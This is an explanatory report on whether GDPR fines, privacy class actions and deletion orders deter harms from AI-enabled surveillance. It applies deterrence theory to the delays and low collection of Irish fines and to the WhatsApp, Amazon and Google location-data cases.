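# Can privacy enforcement and individual compensation deter harms from AI-enabled surveillance?

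## What are these remedies, and when does a penalty deter?

Privacy law governs how companies and public bodies may collect, keep and use information about people. When a company breaks it, the usual consequence is a fine paid to a regulator or damages paid to the people whose information the company took. Courts and regulators can also order the company to stop or delete what it collected.

AI-enabled surveillance means using machine learning to watch, identify or profile people. The clearest example is face search, on which the American firm Clearview AI built its business. A company copies photographs from websites in bulk, and its software turns each face into a face template, a set of numbers that it can match against other faces. A client uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back more pictures of the same person, often with a link that leads to a name. Other systems profile people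 by location and behaviour, using records from phones, apps and advertising trackers. From a few weeks of movements, a model can infer where someone sleeps, works and worships.

Bulk collection of training data fits the definition of AI-enabled surveillance less neatly, since developers usually copy posts, photographs and conversations without intending to watch anyone in particular. It is still relevant because the copying raises the same legal questions and the trained model may be able to identify or profile the people in the data.

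Firms sell commercial spyware mostly to governments, which use it to secretly take data from phones. Much of it needs no AI, but this report includes it because it offers the best-documented test of legal remedies against unlawful data collection, above all in the litigation against the Israeli firm NSO Group.

### The GDPR in outline

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. The United Kingdom has its own version, the UK GDPR. Each country has a national regulator, called a data protection authority, that investigates breaches. In cross-border cases, the lead authority is the one in the country where the firm has its main EU base. The rules also cover companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

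Article 6 requires a company to have a lawful basis before it does anything with personal data. It lists six, of which consent is the best known. A company can also rely on a contract with the person, or on its own "legitimate interests" if the person's interests do not outweigh them. Firms that scrape the web have no contact with the people whose data they copy, so they tend to argue legitimate interests.

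Article 9 sets stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, and any biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. Nobody may use such data unless an exception applies, for instance if the person has given explicit consent or has manifestly made the data public. A face-search case can depend on whether someone who posts a holiday photograph has also made the geometry of their face public.

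Article 58 gives the authorities corrective powers to warn or reprimand a firm, order it to comply, ban it temporarily or permanently from using the data, and order it to erase the data. Article 82 gives individuals a right to compensation for damage from a breach of the regulation, including non-material (non-financial) damage such as distress or loss of control over their data.

Article 83, *General conditions for imposing administrative fines* (2016), requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" in each case. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's guide to the regulation, some breaches carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and others up to €20 million or 4%. The higher ceiling applies to breaches of Articles 6 and 9. Authorities may choose not to fine, and each country decides whether they can fine its public bodies.

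The "whichever is higher" rule makes the ceiling much larger relative to turnover for small firms than for large ones. For a platform with €100 billion in annual turnover, the ceiling is €4 billion, or about two weeks of sales. For a start-up with €5 million in annual turnover, it is four times that amount, which the company almost certainly could not pay.

### Privacy law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Federal statutes protect certain kinds of data, such as medical records, and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The rest is left to the states. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reports that supporters of a national law counted 22 states with privacy statutes in June 2026. Most of these statutes leave enforcement to the state's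 attorney general, its chief legal officer, and give individuals no right to sue over most breaches. The main exception is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which lets individuals sue over face and fingerprint data.

Congress is still trying to pass a federal privacy law. A House Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act, had a hearing on June 3, 2026. Its backers presented it as an American alternative to Europe's rules, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reported that the backers also described it as an extension of the state laws, while opponents told the hearing it would set up a weak framework that favours companies. In the IANS report, critics also said the bill would weaken stronger state laws. By September 2026 there were 49 federal privacy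 bills, according to *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), an article from the compliance vendor Captain Compliance.

Much of the enforcement therefore comes from private lawyers who bring class actions. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The judge must certify the class by finding that it is too large for all its members to join as named plaintiffs, that the members share common legal questions, that the named plaintiffs' claims are typical, and that they and their lawyers will represent the others properly. If the class seeks money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones. Class members then receive notice, and the result binds them unless they opt out, which preserves their right to sue alone. Most certified cases end in a settlement, which the judge must approve, and the lawyers usually take their fee as a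 share of it.

Class actions matter most where each person's loss is tiny or hard to prove. Few lawyers would take a privacy case worth $1,000. BIPA sets statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation that a plaintiff can claim without proving any loss, at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Even at the lower rate, a class of a million people could claim $1 billion, enough to justify years of a lawyer's work. Many terms of service require users to go to private arbitration and give up class actions. That defence is weaker against people whose photographs a firm scraped, because they never agreed to its terms.

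### When a penalty deters

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to the eighteenth century, and its modern form to the economist Gary Becker. In the model in his essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, people break the law when they expect more from it than from the best alternative use of their time and money. The number of offences therefore falls as the probability of conviction or the punishment rises. In the simpler model in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), someone who cares only about the average outcome commits the act if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it.

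Companies often pay years after the breach, and money due later costs less today. Adding that to the rule gives the condition under which a firm that weighs only money will obey the law:

p × F / (1 + r)^t > G

Here p is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the firm ends up paying, and F is the penalty. The number of years between the breach and the payment is t, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return the firm can earn on the money while it waits. G is the gain, the extra profit from breaking the law compared with obeying it, including whatever the firm saved by not asking for consent. F is divided by (1 + r)^t because a firm that must pay F in t years needs to set aside only F / (1 + r)^t now and let it grow.

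A hypothetical firm would gain €100 million from a breach and faces a 50% chance of paying a €400 million penalty in five years. At a 10% annual discount rate, the penalty is equivalent to about €248 million today, so its expected cost is €124 million and the firm complies. With the penalty still at €400 million, the breach becomes profitable if the chance of paying falls to 30%, which cuts the expected cost to €75 million, or if the chance stays at 50% but the case takes eight years, which cuts it to €93 million.

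The condition compares the penalty with the firm's gain, whereas Polinsky and Shavell compare it with the harm. In their basic model, the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability of paying, and a firm whose gain exceeds the harm should go ahead and pay. For example, a factory might reasonably release a pollutant if removing it would cost more than the damage it does. But under privacy law, using someone's biometric data without an Article 9 exception is unlawful no matter how profitable it is. Becker observed that if the aim were only deterrence, the state could raise the probability of punishment close to 1 and set the punishment above the gain, which is the standard the condition expresses. However, he thought so much enforcement would usually cost more than it was worth, and that a sensible society leaves some offences undeterred.

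### How penalties fail

A penalty can be too unlikely to deter. For a breach to be penalised, somebody has to notice it, an authority or a lawyer has to take up the case and win, the decision has to survive appeal, and the money has to be paid. The p in the condition is the chance that all four steps succeed. If each has a 70% chance, p is only about 0.24. The first step may be the least likely to succeed, because most people whose faces are in a scraped database don't know it. Polinsky and Shavell argue that private lawsuits suit wrongs where the victim knows who did it, as with a broken contract, and that public enforcement makes more sense where victims cannot easily tell. Outside privacy, *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies are ever detected.

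In theory, an underfunded regulator can make up for a low probability of detection (p) with a very high fine (F). Polinsky and Shavell show that if offenders are neutral about risk, the state should set the largest fine an offender can pay and spend less on detection. The GDPR largely rules this out because it caps fines and requires them to be proportionate.

One reason a penalty can be too small is that four per cent of turnover has no fixed relation to what a breach earned. It may be enough for a company that makes a small part of its money unlawfully, but a company whose whole product depends on the breach can earn more than that from it every year, and the case may cover many years. Admati and colleagues write that when profits exceed the expected fines, shareholders may come to see the penalties as a "cost of doing business". They cite Atkinson's estimate that the largest violations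 of the US Clean Air Act stayed profitable after the fines.

Delay weakens a penalty in two ways. It reduces the present value of the fine, and it increases G if the firm carries on while the case runs. The second effect is probably larger for a growing business. It is less certain than lawyers tend to assume that delay also makes people fear a penalty less. Dušek and Traxler (2024) found that speeding tickets reduced speeding immediately and for a long time afterwards, with no robust difference between swift and late punishment. In a laboratory experiment, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues varied both when people learned whether they would be punished and when the punishment came, and found that the relation between delay and deterrence was not linear. Both studies concern individuals. Companies with finance departments routinely discount future costs, so the formula seems a better guide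 for firms.

Finally, the defendant may be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little money within reach to pay what it owes. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than $30,000. F in the condition therefore can't count for more than the firm's reachable wealth, whatever fine the regulator announces. Shavell's model covers people who are too poor to pay, but a rich company is in the same position if all its assets are in a country that will not enforce the fine.

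Shavell found that when injurers must pay for any harm they cause, those with less wealth take less care, and the poorest take none. The incentive is stronger when careful injurers owe nothing, and even one that could not pay in full may then choose to be careful. This ought to help privacy law, since a firm that complies owes nothing, but it helps little when complying would mean closing the product. A shop can put up a notice and ask people before scanning their faces, whereas a firm that sells searches of billions of scraped photographs cannot practicably ask the people in them.

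He considered the possible remedies and found fault with each. Compulsory insurance compensates victims, but if the insurer cannot observe its client's conduct, the client may become more careless. A minimum asset requirement excludes small firms that would have behaved well. Making parent companies or shareholders liable works if they have money and can control the firm. Direct safety regulation is only as good as the regulator. Criminal liability can reach people who have no assets to lose, because they can still lose their freedom, but it does so at a high cost to society.

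The argument so far treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Admati and colleagues instead model a company whose shareholders design the manager's pay to maximise profit after fines. If misconduct is still profitable, the shareholders can respond to a higher fine by changing the manager's pay, which can undo much, and sometimes all, of the fine's effect. Fining the manager personally has the same problem, because the company can offer a larger share of the profits, or insurance. Even discounts for firms that report themselves can increase the harm, by making misconduct cheaper. The model assumes that enforcement is too weak, so it is not an argument against penalties large enough to meet the condition for deterrence. It does suggest that raising a fine may achieve nothing if the fine remains too low.

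### Orders to stop and to delete

A fine imposes a cost on the firm but leaves its gain, G, intact. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, stops G from growing once the firm obeys, as does a ban or an erasure order under Article 58. A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, goes further by making the firm destroy the models or algorithms it built with unlawfully obtained data. If the firm broke the law mainly to build the model, it loses most of the gain it hoped for.

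Orders have practical advantages over fines. Nobody needs to estimate G, which only the firm knows, because an order removes it whatever its size. Orders also depend much less on the firm's ability to pay. A start-up with no cash has little to fear from a €20 million fine, but an order can take away its database of faces, which is its only asset. Even when deterrence has failed, an order still ends the harm.

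Whether a deletion order deters still depends on how likely it is and how soon it comes. A firm that expects an order in six years, if at all, can earn six years of income first, and it will keep whatever its engineers learned. Someone also has to verify the deletion, and a company beyond a court's reach can ignore a deletion order as easily as an order to pay.

### Deterring a firm and compensating a victim

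A GDPR fine may deter the company, but it goes to the state, and the people whose data the company misused get nothing from it. Damages go to the victims, but if a court measures them by the victims' loss, they will often be too small to deter, again because of p. If only one breach in four leads to payment, a firm that pays exact compensation in those cases bears on average a quarter of the harm it causes.

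American courts can award punitive damages, which are added to compensation in order to punish and deter. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for deterrence courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If the chance of being held liable is one in four, total damages should be four times the harm, so three quarters of the award is beyond what the victim lost. They are more doubtful about punitive damages as punishment, because when a company pays, its shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees who were to blame.

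Compensation can also succeed without any deterrence. Shavell mentions publicly financed funds that pay victims when the injurer cannot. Such a fund would compensate someone whose phone was hacked by a now-bankrupt spyware maker, but the maker would pay nothing.

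## How long do GDPR fines take, and how much of the money is collected?

Delay and non-payment both weaken a fine, and both have been common in the biggest GDPR cases. The Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of those cases because Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn have their EU headquarters in Ireland. By April 2026 it had imposed just over €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million.

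### From complaint to fine

A cross-border case can start when a person complains to the authority in their own country, which passes the complaint to the lead authority. The lead authority can also open an inquiry on its own initiative, as the Irish regulator did with WhatsApp and Google after complaints came in. The lead authority investigates, hears the firm's side and drafts a decision that sets out the breaches and proposes a penalty. It must then send the draft to the authorities of the other countries concerned, which can object. If the authorities cannot settle the objections among themselves, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of all the national authorities, makes a decision that binds them. The lead authority then adopts the final decision and imposes the fine.

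The case against WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, went through all of these steps. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2021) opened its inquiry on 10 December 2018 into whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. Two years later it sent a draft decision to the other authorities, which could not agree on parts of it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the EDPB then found that WhatsApp had breached certain provisions of the GDPR and required the Irish regulator to change its planned penalties, including the amount of the fines. In its final decision in August 2021, the Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million, two years and eight months after the inquiry opened. The stages that followed took longer.

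### What Ireland has collected

Under Irish law a data protection fine does not become payable until a court confirms it. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page, if the firm does not appeal, the regulator must apply to the Circuit Court to confirm the fine. If the firm appeals, it goes to the Circuit Court or the High Court depending on the sum, and the regulator cannot collect anything until the appeal is over. After confirmation, the regulator sends a payment notice and the firm has 28 days to pay in full. The money goes to the Irish state.

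The same page lists 35 fines, with their status at 20 April 2026. Grouped by the year of the decision, they come to this:

| Year of decision | Imposed | Collected by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €785,000 |
| 2021 | €225.3 million | €261,500 |
| 2022 | €1,077.6 million | €17.6 million |
| 2023 | €1,551.8 million | €1.3 million |
| 2024 | €652.1 million | €40,000 |
| 2025 | €530.8 million | €125,000 |
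| Total | €4,038.3 million | €20.1 million |

The totals match those in *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines* (Foxe, 2026), which were obtained through a freedom of information request in January. Foxe's yearly collection figures differ, such as only €75,000 for 2020. They are probably grouped by the year the money arrived, since the regulator now marks every 2020 fine as collected.

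Organisations have paid 21 of the 35 fines, but only half of one per cent of the total amount fined. Most of the payers are public bodies and small or mid-sized organisations, including the child and family agency Tusla, University College Dublin, a credit union and a courier firm. Meta's €17 million fine from March 2022 makes up about 85% of the money the regulator has collected. No other paid fine exceeds €750,000, and Twitter's was €450,000.

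Nearly all of the rest is under appeal. Meta is contesting eight fines worth €2.83 billion, including two against WhatsApp. TikTok is contesting two worth €875 million, and LinkedIn one of €310 million. Li and Zhang argue in *Does the EU GDPR really bite?* that this pattern threatens the law's deterrent effect, because public discussion of enforcement focuses much more on the sums authorities announce than on the sums they collect.

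Payment comes very late, but the half of one per cent collected so far tells us little about how often the big firms will finally pay, because none of the fines above €17 million has reached the end of its appeal. The Irish regulator told Foxe that it considered none of the fines uncollectable. The companies it fined have the money and do business in Europe, unlike Clearview AI, whose European fines remain unpaid for other reasons.

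The amount outstanding has grown since April. The regulator fined Ireland's health service €300,000 in June 2026 and €645,000 in August, and Google €403 million in September. In November, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an €11 million fine on MTCH, the company that runs Tinder, over users' requests for their personal data. That inquiry had opened nearly seven years earlier, in January 2020. The four fines bring the total imposed to at least €4.45 billion.

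### Google and location data

The Google case concerns profiling people by their movements. It began with research by Forbrukerrådet, the Norwegian consumer organisation, into two Google settings. Location History maps where a person has been with their phone, and Web & App Activity records browsing and searches. *Commercial surveillance by Google. Long delay in GDPR complaints* (2020), by the European consumer federation BEUC, reports that the research showed Google used design tricks to get people to leave both settings on. Seven consumer groups filed complaints on 27 November 2018.

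The Irish regulator took until 4 February 2020 to open an inquiry into whether Google had a valid legal basis for using location data and was open with users about what it did (Data Protection Commission, 2020). The decision came on 21 September 2026, six years and seven months later and almost eight years after the complaints. *Google hit with €403 million GDPR fine over location tracking* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the decision covers Google's conduct from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, until the inquiry opened. The regulator found that Google had used location data from the two settings unlawfully and unfairly, had kept it for longer than necessary, and could not show that a third feature, Location Accuracy on Android phones, complied with the law. Graham Doyle, the deputy commissioner, said people could have been unaware that Google was using their location to influence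 them with adverts or to infer their interests.

The regulator gave Google six months to bring its processing into line. Google replied that the case concerned "historical policies that have since been updated", and that it had changed its practices substantially from 2019 onwards, according to the Associated Press' *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026). Because the case took seven years, either the fine punishes practices that Google had already ended, or Google earned income from unlawful data for several more years before anyone ordered it to stop. The regulator had not published its full decision when it announced the fine, so outsiders could not tell how much of Google's current processing the order would affect.

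By a rough estimate using the deterrence formula, a €403 million fine paid in September 2026 for conduct in spring 2019 is equivalent to about €200 million paid at the time of the breach, assuming a 10% discount rate and no added interest. Four more years in court would reduce that to about €135 million. Google does not owe the money until an Irish court confirms the fine, and the regulator still has three other inquiries into the company open.

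### WhatsApp, Meta and TikTok in the EU courts

WhatsApp appealed its €225 million fine in Ireland and also asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the EDPB decision behind the fine. In December 2022 the court refused to hear the case. It reasoned that the EDPB's decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge the final Irish decision before an Irish judge.

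WhatsApp appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and won on 10 February 2026. The judges held that WhatsApp may challenge the EDPB's binding decision because it affects the company directly, leaving national authorities no discretion over the result. They sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether WhatsApp broke the law. By then the inquiry was more than seven years old, and the EU courts had settled only that WhatsApp could sue. The losing side can appeal the General Court's next ruling on points of law.

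The regulator told Foxe that many of the other Irish fines depend on this case. They include Meta's €1.2 billion fine, the largest on the Irish list, which the Data Protection Commission (2023) imposed because Meta kept sending European Facebook users' data to the United States after a Court of Justice ruling on such transfers. LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026) expects the February ruling to let similar stalled appeals by Meta and TikTok proceed before the EU judges. The ruling should therefore get delayed cases moving, but it also confirms that a large firm can fight the same fine in two court systems, which may well lengthen individual cases.

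While the Irish rule stands, a big firm has good reason to appeal even if it expects to lose. If Meta can earn 5% a year on €1.2 billion, it makes €60 million for each year the case lasts, surely far more than it spends on lawyers.

### Amazon's annulled fine

In Luxembourg the appeal has gone further, and the regulator lost the fine. After a complaint from France, the national regulator, the CNPD, opened an investigation in 2019 into how Amazon used personal data to target advertising. In July 2021 it fined Amazon €746 million and ordered it to change its practices, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day of non-compliance. The CNPD rejected Amazon's argument that its legitimate interests allowed the advertising.

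Amazon appealed in October 2021. The first hearing was in January 2024, and the Administrative Tribunal upheld the decision in full in March 2025. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the fine and the order remained suspended while Amazon took the case to the higher Administrative Court.

On 12 March 2026 that court annulled the fine. It agreed with the CNPD on most of the breaches, including the central point about legitimate interests, but the CNPD had never examined whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently. An authority must establish one or the other before it fines anyone. The Court of Justice first stated this rule in December 2023, more than two years after the CNPD's decision, but its interpretations apply from the date a law took effect, so the rule still bound the CNPD. Paperjam (2026) reports that the Luxembourg judges also found that the CNPD had moved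 almost automatically from finding breaches to imposing a fine, without considering whether another measure would be more suitable.

The case is now back with the CNPD, which may impose a new fine of any size the GDPR allows, or no fine. Amazon told Paperjam that it had worked in good faith under an "ambiguous new privacy law" that came with no clear guidance, and it may argue the same before the CNPD. Other fines from before December 2023 can be challenged on the same ground as Amazon's if the authority did not assess fault.

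The CNPD (2026) presented the outcome as a success because Amazon had by then changed its advertising practices. Both sides told the court in January 2026 that Amazon now relied on users' consent, and the CNPD considered the new arrangement compliant. The order therefore achieved its purpose, even though the fine did not stand. It is less clear why Amazon made the change, since the order was suspended and the daily penalty was not running. The change also did not recover whatever Amazon had earned from the old arrangement.

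### Should firms pay before they appeal?

The companies have a stronger case for the present system than the Irish totals suggest. They have a right to appeal, and regulators do make mistakes. Amazon would have paid €746 million under a decision that the court later threw out. In December 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut a separate €32 million fine on Amazon's warehouse business to €15 million after finding that some of the employee monitoring the regulator had punished was lawful. According to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026), WhatsApp argued that the EDPB is an "unelected authority" whose decisions affect businesses and people across the EU, and that those affected should be able to challenge it. The Court of Justice agreed that WhatsApp could.

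Whether the firm or the state should hold the money during an appeal is a separate question. In Ireland and Luxembourg, the firm has held it. In France, an appeal does not suspend an administrative decision unless a judge orders it, so the fine falls due while the case goes on, and the state repays it if the firm wins. The European Commission takes a middle approach to competition fines, letting a company that appeals either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

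Requiring companies to pay fines before their appeals are decided would remove most of the profit from delay and leave the right of appeal intact. The main risk is that a small firm could go bankrupt over a fine that a court would later have cancelled, although a judge with the power to suspend payment could prevent this. Companies the size of Meta or Google are unlikely to face comparable hardship. Ireland could make the change by amending its Data Protection Act, which contains the confirmation rule.

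### New deadlines from April 2027

The EU has chosen to speed up investigations rather than appeals, through the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), usually called the GDPR Procedural Regulation. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027 to cross-border cases that begin after that date, so none of the inquiries described above will benefit.

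Under the new rules, the authority that receives a complaint has six weeks to pass it to the presumed lead authority. Once the lead authority confirms that the case is its own, it has three months to send the other authorities a summary of the key issues, including the possible penalties, and they have four weeks to comment. This is meant to bring out disagreements early, whereas in the WhatsApp case they surfaced after two years. Before the lead authority finalises a draft that finds a breach, it must give the firm three to six weeks to respond. According to the law firm Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, the draft decision is due within 15 months, with one possible extension of 12 months in exceptionally complex cases. Straightforward cases can follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit.

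These limits would have affected the older cases unevenly. WhatsApp's draft took 24 months, within the extended limit of 27, and most of the delay came later, in court. Google's draft would have been due by about May 2022 at the latest, more than four years before the fine.

The deadlines also have limited force, because a step that an authority takes late is still valid, and so is the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes that a missed deadline will count when a court considers whether the authority has failed to handle a complaint properly. This gives some leverage to complainants who can afford to sue the regulator, but the regulator faces no automatic consequence. Civil rights advocates consider the provisions insufficient, according to heise online's *GDPR*.

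Another part of the regulation could reduce the number of fines. When a complaint is about an individual's rights, such as access to their own data, an authority may close it as "devoid of purpose" if the firm shows that it has stopped the breach. The complainant then has four weeks to object. This will get many people what they asked for much sooner, but it also lets a firm ignore requests until someone complains, then comply and usually face no further action. The lead authority can still use its corrective powers when another authority has closed the complaint.

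The regulation does not change when a fine becomes payable. A future Irish case could reach a draft decision in 15 months, but collecting the fine could still take years because a court must confirm it first.

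## Do GDPR fines cost firms more than they gain from breaking the rules?

GDPR fines probably don't cost the largest platforms more than they gain from breaking the rules, although nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much they gain. The GDPR allows fines large enough to exceed the gain in most cases, but authorities have fined the richest companies far less than the maximum, and most complaints end without any fine. Fines have worked better where the unlawful surveillance was secondary to the firm's main business.

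### How an authority calculates a fine

The caps of 2% and 4% apply to the worldwide turnover of the whole corporate group in the year before the decision. Below the cap each authority has discretion, but the EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) set out a common method. The authority first identifies the conduct it is punishing and decides whether it counts as one breach or several. It then rates the seriousness of the breach, considering how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company acted intentionally and how sensitive the data were. The EDPB counts location data among the kinds that call for a stricter response.

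The rating sets the starting amount, which is up to 10% of the legal maximum for a breach of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium seriousness, and 20% to 100% for high seriousness. The authority then raises or lowers this amount for aggravating and mitigating factors, checks it against the legal maximum, and finally asks whether the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

Small companies can get a very large reduction in the starting amount. In one EDPB example, a dating app with a turnover of €500,000 sold its customers' sensitive data to data brokers. Because the breach is highly serious, the starting amount would be between €4 million and €20 million, but the authority cuts it to 0.25%, or €10,000 to €50,000. The app may well have earned more than that from the brokers. For a start-up with a turnover of €5 million, the reduced starting amount would be between €12,000 and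 €400,000. Authorities don't have to apply the reduction, and they can still raise the fine up to the cap.

The method gives little weight to what the company gained. The EDPB says economic gain "could be" an aggravating factor if the case provides information about profit, but authorities don't have to look for that information. In another example, a sports club with a turnover of €150 million scans its customers' faces at the door without a valid exception under Article 9. The authority sets a starting amount of €2 million and raises it to €2.6 million because it fined the same club two years earlier for fingerprint turnstiles. The example includes no estimate of what the club saved on reception staff. Authorities also don't have to state their starting amount or the weight they gave each factor, so outsiders often can't check whether a fine exceeded the gain.

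### When an authority should fine at all

In September 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines with five steps for the earlier decision of whether to fine a company or use another measure, such as a reprimand. First, the authority checks that the law provides for a fine for the breach. Second, it checks that it can fine this particular company. Third, it establishes whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, which the Luxembourg regulator failed to do in the Amazon case. Fourth, it weighs the aggravating and mitigating factors. A minor breach will generally lead to a reprimand, but for any other breach there is a "strong presumption" in favour of a fine. Fifth, the authority asks whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and it may depart from the presumption if it has reason to in that case.

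According to DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz* (2026), a German newsletter for data protection officers, neither a clean record nor legally required cooperation counts in a company's favour. Fixing the problem before an investigation starts can count, as can a voluntary report. Economic gain from a breach weighs clearly against treating it as minor. A company that ignored existing EDPB guidelines cannot claim that it misunderstood the law.

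If authorities follow the draft, the chance of a fine should rise once they have found a breach. The effect on p, the chance that a company is fined at all, will be smaller, because the presumption does not affect breaches that nobody notices or complaints that an authority closes without a finding. Authorities would also consider the company's gain when deciding whether to impose a fine, but considering it when setting the amount would stay optional. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 13 November 2026.

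### A few huge fines and thousands of small ones

The law firm CMS's public database held 3,062 GDPR fines by 1 March 2026, according to its *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026). The 2,685 with complete details totalled about €6.11 billion, an average of €2.28 million each. DLA Piper, another law firm, counted €7.1 billion by January in its *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Most of the difference is probably Amazon's €746 million fine, which the court annulled after DLA Piper published.

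A few very large fines raise the average well above the typical fine. The ten largest fines in the CMS data add up to about €4.2 billion, more than two thirds of the total. Six are against Meta, two against TikTok, one against LinkedIn and one against Uber. The remaining 2,675 average about €0.7 million, and that average still includes a few fines above €100 million. In the same data, Spain publishes more fines than any other country, but its average fine is much lower than most countries'.

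Databases of GDPR fines include some that have little to do with the GDPR. One is the €325 million fine that France imposed on Google in September 2025. Its legal basis was French rules on cookies and electronic marketing, according to the EDPB's *French SA* summary. The GDPR's lead-authority system does not cover the cookie rules, so the French regulator could fine Google without waiting for Ireland.

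### The largest fines against turnover and cash flow

The table compares three of the best-known fines with the revenue and free cash flow each company reported for the year before the decision. Free cash flow is the money left after running costs and investments such as data centres.

| Fine | Revenue | Fine as share of revenue | Fine as share of the 4% cap | Days of free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
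| Meta, May 2023, €1.2 billion | $116.6 billion | 1.1% | 28% | 26 |
| Amazon, July 2021, €746 million (annulled) | $386.1 billion | 0.23% | 6% | 10 |
| Google, September 2026, €403 million | $403 billion | 0.11% | 3% | 2 |

Google's fine equals about ten hours of its parent company Alphabet's 2025 revenue, which Fortune (2026) gives as $403 billion. The sums are also small per person. Surfshark's *GDPR breaches led to over €1B in fines in 2025* (2026) divides TikTok's €530 million fine by the app's roughly 200 million European users to get €2.65 each.

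Measuring a fine in days of free cash flow can mislead, because cash flow varies so much from year to year. Meta's more than doubled in 2023, to about $43 billion, so the same fine equals 26 days of its 2022 cash flow but only 11 days of its 2023 cash flow. Amazon's was negative in 2021, when it was spending heavily on warehouses and data centres, but it could still afford to pay a fine.

The most widely quoted comparison comes from Proton, a company that sells encrypted email. TechRadar's *Big Tech needs less than a month* reports Proton's estimate that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Amazon could pay off the $7.8 billion in fines they received in 2025 in about 28 days. The estimate that Alphabet could pay its $4.2 billion in about three weeks is consistent with the company's reported free cash flow of about $73 billion. But the four companies could not all pay within 28 days, because by Proton's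 own numbers Amazon would need 86. The 28-day figure looks like an average of the four companies' times. The total also includes competition fines, so it is a poor measure of what privacy law costs these companies.

A fine of 0.1% of revenue would still deter a breach that earned 0.01%. But the table shows how little a very large business has to earn from a breach for it to be profitable despite the fine.

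### The odds of a fine

The campaign group noyb, which files complaints against companies, calculated from EDPB statistics that 1.3% of the cases before authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine (*Data Protection Day*, 2025). The rate was highest in Slovakia, at 6.84%. It was 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands. In Spain, one of the more active countries, the regulator received 15,128 complaints in 2022 and issued 378 fines. By comparison, Spanish authorities issued 3.7 million speeding tickets that year.

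A p of 1.3% is too low for a company like Google, because many complaints are unfounded or trivial, and an authority can deal with a thousand complaints about the same cookie banner in one decision. Meta has received nine Irish fines, so its chance of a fine for a major breach must be far higher than 1.3%. For an obscure data broker, p could easily be lower, because the people in its files have never heard of it and will not complain.

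Fines can also shrink after they are announced. The UK regulator planned to fine British Airways £183 million over a data breach but settled on £20 million in 2020, partly because of the pandemic. That year, a German court cut a €9.55 million fine on the telecoms company 1&1 by 90%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Deterring Data Privacy Violations in Big Tech* describes both cases and quotes the consultant Valerie Lyons, who sees appeals as worthwhile because the possible reduction is larger than the legal costs. A company should therefore expect F to be lower than the announced fine.

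### A worked example with Google's location fine

The previous section discounted Google's fine for delay but left out the chance of paying. With both, the left-hand side of the deterrence condition, p × F / (1 + r)^t > G, is the break-even gain. If the breach earned Google more than that, it paid. The calculation assumes that:

- F is €403 million, and Google knew this in advance.
- The breach ran from May 2018 to February 2020, the period the Irish regulator examined, and all the gain arrived at its midpoint, around the end of March 2019.
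- The discount rate r is 10% a year, and no interest accrues on the fine.
- Google pays either in September 2026, when the decision came out (t = 7.5), or four years later after an appeal (t = 11.5).
- Google has no other costs from the breach, such as lawyers' fees or lost customers.

| Chance of paying (p) | Break-even gain if paid in September 2026 | Break-even gain if paid in September 2030 |
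|---|---|---|
| 100% | €197 million | €135 million |
| 75% | €148 million | €101 million |
| 50% | €99 million | €67 million |
| 25% | €49 million | €34 million |
| 1.3% | €2.6 million | €1.8 million |

Alphabet's revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa over those twenty months was a little over €70 billion. Even if payment in September 2026 had been certain, the breach was profitable overall if it added more than about 0.27% of that revenue to profit. If the chance of payment was 50%, the threshold was about 0.14%.

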